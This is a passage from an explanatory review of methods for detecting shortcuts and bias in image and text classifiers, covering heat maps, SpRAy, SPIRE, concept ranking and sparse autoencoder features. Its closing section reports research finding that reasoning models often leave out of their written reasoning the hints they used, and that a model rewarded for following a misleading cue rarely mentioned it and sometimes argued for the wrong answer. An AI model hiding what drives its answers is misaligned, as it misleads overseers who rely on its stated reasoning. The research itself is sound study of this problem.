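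Even these six studies don't directly test protection against a shortcut. They concern wrong predictions, and a model can be wrong about a patient while relying on the right part of the image, in which case the doctor sees nothing wrong in the heat map. Explanations have a better chance of helping when the model is biased, because it relies on the wrong features consistently and a heat map might reveal them. Ud Din and colleagues do not count studies of deliberately biased models separately. At least one of the 51 studies concerns bias, but it describes MEDebiaser, a system that uses clinicians' feedback to reduce bias in image classifiers, which is a different task from using a model's advice.

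The JAMA study is not among the 51, although it had 457 participants, almost four times as many as the largest study in the review. The median study had ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias in their methods.

The two studies with favourable results give some support to the idea that better explanations would help. One showed clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases instead of a heat map. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that these formats work because people have to compare alternatives instead of just looking at a highlighted area. But the studies had only 10 and 16 participants, and in the one with similar cases, accuracy rose only from 78.8% to 80.9%. It also isn't obvious how either format would reveal a bias towards old age. If the similar cases were all old people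 with pneumonia, for instance, they might make the wrong diagnosis more convincing.

Heat maps did worse in the more rigorous studies. In one, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last gain was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes surgeons made because of the maps were wrong. In another study, 45 emergency doctors received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps while working with COVID-19 patients, and did not change their diagnoses. Doctors under real conditions may therefore rely on a model less than survey participants do, which would reduce both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice.

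### Displays that make a biased model look better

An explanation can also increase reliance on a biased model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) studied displays full of accurate information that doesn't help a user assess the model. They used records of about 20,000 people who took the bar exam, the US test for becoming a lawyer, between 1991 and 1997. Their model used only race and gender, and predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass.

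This rule was 93.7% accurate, which is worse than the 94.8% accuracy of predicting a pass for everyone. The participants saw at most the first figure, which seems high on its own.

The researchers randomly assigned 83 people recruited online to one of three displays:

- **Baseline** (28 people): the candidate's profile, the model's decision, and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model.
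- **Model** (27 people): the same, plus statistics on the model's accuracy.
- **Everything** (28 people): all of this, plus charts comparing the candidate with others on each feature, and short profiles of three similar candidates.

Each person looked at eight candidates and predicted whether each one would pass. People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups combined. Following the model also caused a larger share of their errors, 89.3% compared with 75.3% in the other groups. They trusted the model more than the baseline group did and were more satisfied with the explanation than either of the other groups.

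The two groups with more information also rated the model as fairer with respect to race, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 in the baseline group. Their ratings of its gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly from the baseline group's. Twelve of the 28 people in the baseline group mentioned a problem with race or gender, more than in either other group, so some people noticed the pattern from the candidates and decisions alone. Nobody correctly identified what the model used.

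These results don't show that a genuine feature attribution would mislead people. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the model's reliance on race and gender. SHAP, for example, would have given every other feature a score of zero if it treated the features as independent. The display instead showed all the features in the data, which encouraged people to think the model used grades and test scores.

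The profiles of similar candidates were also misleading, because they showed whether those people had really passed, not what the model predicted for them. This helped to hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail. Because the fullest display added the profiles and the charts together, the experiment can't show which of them made people agree with the model more. To find out whether a real attribution would counteract the effect, researchers would need a fourth group that also saw how much each feature contributed to the decision.

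## Searching for shortcuts that nobody has named

The clinicians in the last section each saw three predictions from a biased model, too few to notice that it treated all old patients alike. An engineer who reads heat maps one at a time can miss a shortcut for a similar reason, because many of the inputs may not contain it. Several methods therefore search a whole dataset, or the features inside a model, and produce a short list of possible shortcuts. The engineer doesn't have to guess the feature in advance, but she still has to recognise it and judge whether the model should be using it.

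### Sorting heat maps into groups

Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) looks for groups of similar heat maps. If a model recognises some horses by their shape and others by a tag in the corner, the heat maps for the two sets of pictures should differ.

1. SpRAy computes a heat map for every picture of interest, usually with LRP, and often shrinks the maps to make the next steps faster and more robust.
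2. It measures how similar each pair of maps is: s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²). Here h_i and h_j are the two maps as lists of numbers, and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. It can keep only each map's links to its nearest neighbours and set the rest to zero.
3. It puts these similarities in a matrix S and computes L = I − D⁻¹S, where I is the identity matrix and D contains the total similarity of each map to the others. It then finds the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues.
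4. It uses each map's entries in those eigenvectors as new coordinates, and either runs a clustering algorithm on them or draws them as points on a page.
5. A person opens the pictures in each cluster and works out what they have in common.

Two maps a distance σ apart have a similarity of 0.61, while two maps 4σ apart have a similarity of only 0.0003. The third step uses these differences to find groups. Multiplying a vector by L takes each map's value and subtracts the weighted average of its neighbours' values, so an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue changes little between similar maps. If the maps form two groups with no links between them, a vector that is 1 on one group and 0 on the other has an eigenvalue of zero, so the new coordinates separate the groups perfectly.

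Delzer and Bender demonstrate this with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all the remaining digits white. SpRAy separated the zeros into two clusters, those that the model recognised by colour and those that it recognised by shape.

SpRAy can also sort attributions from a network's intermediate layers, which a person could not read as pictures. This may help when two features occupy the same pixels, such as a background's texture and colour, because a deeper layer may represent them separately.

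In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues used SpRAy on the horse pictures in a standard benchmark. One cluster contained pictures whose heat maps were bright on a photographer's tag. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing this shortcut. When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse picture, the classifier no longer detected a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier detected one.

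The cluster alone would have been weaker evidence. Heat maps can highlight a watermark that a model ignores, so tagged pictures could form a cluster even if the model did not use the tag. A person also had to notice the tag and decide that it had nothing to do with horses, although this was easy because the tag was text.

### Finding ten pictures among a thousand

Many methods for correcting a biased model require knowing which pictures contain the spurious feature, and SpRAy is one of the few ways to find out without labelling every picture by hand. Delzer and Bender tested how well it could sort the pictures in a harder case, where exceptions to the correlation were very rare.

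They made two versions of each of four datasets, with 1,000 pictures in each version for training and validation. In the first version, the spurious feature matched the class in 98% of pictures, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the second, half of one class had the feature, and only the other class had a small group of ten pictures. In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, a follicle's size was naturally correlated with its maturity.

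The networks they trained on these data relied heavily on shortcuts. One network had to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, and the background's brightness usually matched the answer. Its accuracy was 97.5% on validation data with the same correlation and 51.1% on a balanced test set.

The table shows how well SpRAy found the small groups. The last column is calculated from the group sizes and percentages that Delzer and Bender published.

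| Dataset | Spurious feature | Pictures in the small groups | Pictures SpRAy put there | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, first version | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, second version | Background brightness | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling faces, first version | Boldness of a watermark | 10 and 10 | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Smiling faces, second version | Boldness of a watermark | 10 | No usable result | – |
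| Blond hair, both versions | Person's gender | 10 and 10; 10 | No usable result | – |
| Tissue samples, first version | Colour cast from the hospital | 10 and 10 | No usable result for one class; 11 | 8 |
| Tissue samples, second version | Colour cast from the hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Size | 125 and 114 | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

SpRAy worked well only for the squares. Among unsmiling faces, it put 30 pictures in the group with bold watermarks, but only six belonged there. For the second version of the tissue samples, it found nine of the ten exceptions but put about a third of the pictures from the other class in the wrong group.

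The watermark result is surprising, since SpRAy is best known for finding a photographer's tag. But every face had a watermark and only its boldness varied, so the pictures didn't divide cleanly into those with the feature and those without it. Ten exceptions may also be too varied to form their own cluster.

Even these results needed a lot of human work. Clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew boundaries by hand on plots of the heat maps' new coordinates. They tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and plotting methods. One plotting method often split the large group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who didn't know how many groups to expect. Clear heat maps did not always produce good clusters.

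They also knew which feature they were looking for, so they could tell when a setting had worked. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could reproduce the results. The study therefore tests SpRAy on known shortcuts, which favoured it in this respect.

Using SpRAy, Delzer and Bender found two features that they had not been looking for. Some tissue samples had a black bar across part of the picture, and all of these samples belonged to the same class. In the blond hair dataset, SpRAy often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender suspect that both features became correlated with the labels by chance when they selected the pictures. These features are closer to unknown shortcuts than any they had planted, but nobody tested whether the networks relied on them.

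Correcting a model with the wrong groups can make it worse. Delzer and Bender measured the follicle classifier's accuracy for each of the four combinations of maturity and size, then averaged the four figures. One correction method raised this average from 72.5% to 79.8% when it used the true groups, but lowered it to 68.8% when it used the groups SpRAy found.

### Judging altered pictures instead of naming the feature

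An expert can also help find a shortcut without naming it. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, another method in the same study, alters each picture until the model changes its answer. A teacher, who would normally be a human expert, then says which class the altered picture shows. Suppose a model changes its answer from "not smiling" to "smiling" when the watermark gets bolder. The teacher looks at the mouth, sees that the person still isn't smiling, and rejects the model's new answer.

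The share of changes that the teacher accepts measures how far the model relies on the right features. It can reveal a problem even if every available picture comes from the same biased source. Retraining on the rejected pictures also helps weaken the correlation, because they show the spurious feature with the wrong class.

Delzer and Bender found that one round of this raised the average accuracy across groups in eight of nine cases. For the squares with two small groups, the average rose from 51.1% to 94.5%. In the ninth case, the second version of the tissue samples, the average did not change, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%.

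In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, not a person. The researchers generated four altered pictures for each original, so a human expert would have to judge 4,000 altered pictures for a set of 1,000 originals. The expert might also make mistakes that the network did not.

### The COVID-19 X-ray audit

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee combined altered pictures with other evidence in their 2021 audit of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another, so a network could do well by learning to tell the sources apart. In the audit, a network trained on such data had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but about 0.70 on X-rays from elsewhere.

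The researchers found the drop by testing the network on outside data, without using any explanation. The drop was evidence that much of what the network had learned did not carry over to other hospitals, but it could not identify the cause. To look for the cause, the researchers used heat maps and an image generator that made negative X-rays look positive to the network, and the reverse. Both methods highlighted features outside the lungs, including the markers that radiographers use to label a patient's left or right side. Swapping these markers between X-rays changed the network's outputs, which confirmed that it was responding to them.

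A 2018 study of pneumonia had already found a network that relied on the markers, so the shortcut was not wholly unknown. A person also had to recognise that the markers had no medical meaning. The audit's explanations were still useful because the drop in accuracy could have had many causes. DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing on outside data can miss a shortcut if it is also present at the new hospitals, as it might be if they use a similar style of marker.

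### Removing every object in turn

If the possible shortcuts are objects in a photograph, software can test all of them. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced a method for this called SPIRE. It takes photographs that contain two objects, covers one of them, and counts how often the model's prediction about the other changes. It repeats this for every ordered pair of objects (6,320 pairs for 80 kinds of object) and ranks the pairs by how often the prediction changed.

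In COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, hiding the people changed the model's answer about tennis rackets 63% of the time. The model had probably learned to associate rackets with people because most photographs of rackets also have people in them. The researchers also checked this on unaltered photographs, since a grey box over a person could itself confuse a model. The model detected 86.6% of rackets in photographs with people and 41.2% in photographs without.

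The researchers also give an example in which a gradient map would have been misleading. The model failed to detect the racket once the person was gone, and it detected a racket after they had removed the racket and left the person. Someone looking at the map, however, could conclude that the model was ignoring the person.

A user can run SPIRE without first suspecting a link between people and tennis rackets. But someone has to outline the objects in the photographs beforehand, and the basic search covers only those objects. It would miss a watermark or a colour cast that nobody had labelled. The user also has to decide which of the patterns SPIRE finds are spurious.

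### Ranking thousands of words

A newer method, visual concept ranking, tests words instead of outlined objects. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, studied models that take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Their method extends TCAV, which requires the user to choose each concept and collect examples of it. Visual concept ranking instead tries up to 20,000 common English words and a list of medical terms.

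1. A second model, CLIP, scores how well each word fits each picture. CLIP was trained on pictures and their captions, so nobody has to label the pictures.
2. For each word, the method fits a linear regression that predicts these scores from the activations in one layer of the model under study. The weights of the regression, scaled to length 1, give the word's direction v.
3. Like TCAV, it calculates how the model's answer would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction, but it averages the change over all the pictures: ψ = average of ∇S(a) · v. Here a is the activations for a picture, and S is the log probability of an answer such as "malignant", adjusted for the answer's length.
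4. It repeats this on random resamples of the pictures and keeps the words whose average effect differs significantly from zero, after a strict correction for the number of words.

Testing 20,000 words on 328 pictures took between 60 and 90 seconds on one graphics card, about eight seconds longer than testing 500 words. The correction for testing many words is strict, but the significance test treats every resample as new evidence even though they all come from the same pictures. Enough resamples could therefore make almost any nonzero effect significant, so the ranking is more useful for identifying possible shortcuts than for proving that they exist.

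Janizek and colleagues first checked the method on simple drawings, such as squares and circles. They trained models in which each feature was linked to the answer to a different degree, and measured how much the feature actually affected the output. The method's scores correlated with these effects at 0.53 overall, and above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed for the other two pairs, left or right and top or bottom. Heat maps would suit those pairs better, since they are best at showing position.

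They then tested visual concept ranking on pictures in which the correlations from the training data were reversed. In the training data, a feature such as a green object appeared in 10% of the positive examples and 90% of the negative ones. In the pictures used for the search, it appeared in 80% of the positive examples and 20% of the negative ones. Visual concept ranking found the right direction of the feature's effect in 92% of 60 trials, compared with 18% for a method that only looks for correlations between CLIP's scores and the model's answers. This is good evidence that visual concept ranking uses more than the correlations in the search pictures, at least for simple drawings. But the test checked only the direction of the effect, so it doesn't show how often the method would wrongly flag a feature that a model ignores.

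### Purple ink on skin

Janizek and colleagues also used the method to investigate why a few labelled examples of skin lesions made the commercial model GPT-4o better at recognising cancer on darker skin but worse on lighter skin. The same thing happened with OpenFlamingo, an open model that they could search because its internal workings are available.

The words that raised the probability of "malignant" included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", a medical term for small bleeds under the skin. The pictures that best matched these words showed blue or purple ink instead. Dermatologists often mark a lesion with ink before sampling it, so ink is a sign that a doctor already found the lesion suspicious. For darker skin, the words were significant with and without examples in the prompt. For lighter skin, they were significant only without examples.

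The researchers tested this prediction by adding purple dots to computer-generated pictures of healthy skin. The dots raised the probability of "malignant" in the same three situations but not in the fourth. This confirms that the ink had an effect, but the pictures contained no lesions, so the test can't show how many real diagnoses the ink would change.

Other researchers had already reported in 2020 that skin cancer models could rely on ink. The new finding was that the effect depended on both the prompt and the patient's skin, and the method found this without a person suggesting ink. But a person had to look at the pictures and realise that "tattoo" meant ink. Similarly, in the drawings, the expected names for empty and filled shapes were not significant, but "loops" and "spots" were. The researchers used those names after seeing the results, so the scores for these features are probably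 somewhat too favourable.

Another search found that "neck", "collar" and "hair" lowered the predicted probability of cancer. The matching pictures showed faces, necks and scalps, and generated pictures of these areas did get lower probabilities than pictures of plain skin. This is less clearly a shortcut, because skin cancer is more common on some parts of the body than on others. A close-up of skin also differs from a picture of a face in ways other than body part. A dermatologist would have to judge how much weight, if any, the location deserves.

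The method needs access to a model's gradients, so outsiders can't use it on commercial models that they reach only over the internet.

### Descriptions of pictures that the model prefers

Visual concept ranking needs a set of pictures, and it can miss a shortcut that appears in none of them. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by generating its own pictures. It starts with a sentence that has some words left blank. A language model fills in the blanks, an image generator draws the result, and the classifier scores the picture. The system then adjusts the language model's input so that the model chooses words that lead to higher scores. After about ten minutes per class, it produces a description of what the classifier responds to.

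The method can then generate 50 such pictures, have a commercial AI model caption them, and prompt the same kind of model to write a report on any bias. In one example, the researchers examined the five internal features that were most active for the class "dog sled" in a well-known image classifier and found that none corresponded to a sled.

To test whether the words could help correct a model, Carnemolla and colleagues used them to pick out groups of pictures that might contain a spurious feature, then trained a new model to do well on its worst group. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group was 90.5%, compared with 62.6% for ordinary training and 89.9% for training with the true groups. On a dataset of blond and non-blond faces, it was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% and 90.0%. Retraining required training data, although the search did not. Both datasets are standard benchmarks whose biases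 researchers already knew.

For a third test, the researchers trained two classifiers to tell people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained the biased one on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other, and the control on balanced data. People then rated the system's reports for accuracy and clarity on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.20 and 4.10 for the two classes of the biased model, and 3.89 and 3.88 for the control.

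These ratings don't show that the reports would help someone find an unknown bias, because the raters already knew about the biases. A reader who knows that men are overrepresented will find it easy to agree with a report that mentions men. The ratings also don't measure how often a report wrongly claimed that the balanced classifier had a gender bias, which would have been the most useful thing to learn from the control.

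The image generator, the captions and the report could each add bias. To check for this, the researchers started some searches with a misleading word, such as "lion" for the class "tiger", and the system still found features of the right class. When they added the main feature from each report to the image generator's prompt, the classifier's response became stronger. This is evidence that the features affected the classifier's response, but not that a reader could tell the harmless ones from the shortcuts.

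### A dictionary of visible parts

The features inside two networks are hard to compare because each network represents the world differently. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative called DictXAI, which breaks the input itself into parts from a fixed list, such as short pen strokes for handwritten digits. The list can come from a formula, laboratory measurements, or an algorithm that learns common patterns in the data.

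For a picture x and a dictionary of parts d_j, the method looks for the amounts α_j that minimise

½ ‖Σ α_j d_j − x‖² + λ Σ |α_j|

The first term makes the parts approximately add up to the picture, and the second keeps most of the amounts at zero. The remainder becomes one extra part, so the total matches the picture exactly and the model's output stays the same. An attribution method then scores the parts instead of the pixels. The simplest method removes one part and measures how much the output changes: R_j = f(x) − f(x − α_j d_j).

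Schnake and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. They added a watermark (a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature) to every training picture of a 6, and trained five networks for each type of watermark. They then removed the parts that overlapped most with the watermark and trained new networks on the cleaned pictures. They measured accuracy on a shifted test set in which the watermark was equally common on all digits.

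For all three kinds of watermark, the new networks' best accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of the accuracy of networks trained without watermarks. Removing pixels with LRP was less precise. For the signature, for example, accuracy peaked after removing 1.0% of the dictionary's parts, compared with 5.7% of the pixels. Four other methods did much worse, especially on the stripe and the dotted line.

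The results on the shifted test set are strong evidence that the method can remove a shortcut, but the experiment did not test whether it can find one. The researchers told the software where the watermark was, to simulate a person who had already spotted it. They also report accuracy at the best point on each curve, and a user without a shifted test set would not know how many parts to remove to reach that point.

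If a shortcut isn't in a fixed dictionary, its effect will be spread over the dictionary's parts or end up in the remainder, and neither has a name that identifies the shortcut. A learned dictionary can include the shortcut because it is learned from the biased data, but then a person has to look at each part and work out what it is.

### Features inside a language model

Researchers can also search for shortcuts in a text classifier's internal features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites the neurons' activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. These features are often easier to name.

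In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such features to correct a classifier that predicted a person's profession from a short biography. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so nothing in the data distinguished profession from gender. Before the correction, the classifier identified the profession only about 62% of the time on a balanced test set, because it had mostly learned to identify gender.

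The researchers first identified the internal features that most affected the classifier's output. They then read the text on which each feature was active and judged whether the feature was relevant to the profession. Some features responded to words such as "she" or to women's names, and others to words about nursing or academic work. When the researchers switched off the features they considered irrelevant, accuracy on the balanced test set rose to about 88%. After further training with those features switched off, it reached about 93%, roughly the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

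The researchers used the balanced test set to confirm both the shortcut and the correction, but they did not need it to choose the features. Many other methods do need at least a few examples that break the correlation. SpRAy, for example, would have had no female professors to group.

But the researchers already knew the shortcut when they judged the features, because they had built the data so that gender was the only thing wrong with it. Someone without that knowledge would also have to decide about less obvious features, such as one for words about caring for others. That feature might reflect a nurse's work or a stereotype about women, and switching it off could remove real evidence. People also can't judge a feature correctly if its name is misleading, as with the "tattoo" that turned out to be ink.

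### A model's own account of its reasons

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If this text fully described how they reached the answer, an engineer could search for shortcuts by reading it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether the written reasoning of two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, was this complete.

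The researchers asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours a certain answer. Adding the hint, like pasting a tag onto an X-ray, tests whether the added cue changes the model's answer. If the model switched to the answer the hint pointed to, it had evidently used the hint. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

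A second experiment was closer to how models learn shortcuts. The researchers trained a model in settings where a cue in the question pointed to a wrong answer, and they rewarded the model for giving that answer. The model learned to follow the cue on more than 99% of questions, but in most settings it mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. Sometimes it wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead.

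An engineer can still treat a cue that appears in the written reasoning as a lead, and test it by removing the cue from the question. But a cue's absence from the reasoning is poor evidence that the model ignored it. The researchers could measure such omissions only because they had planted the cues themselves and knew what to look for.
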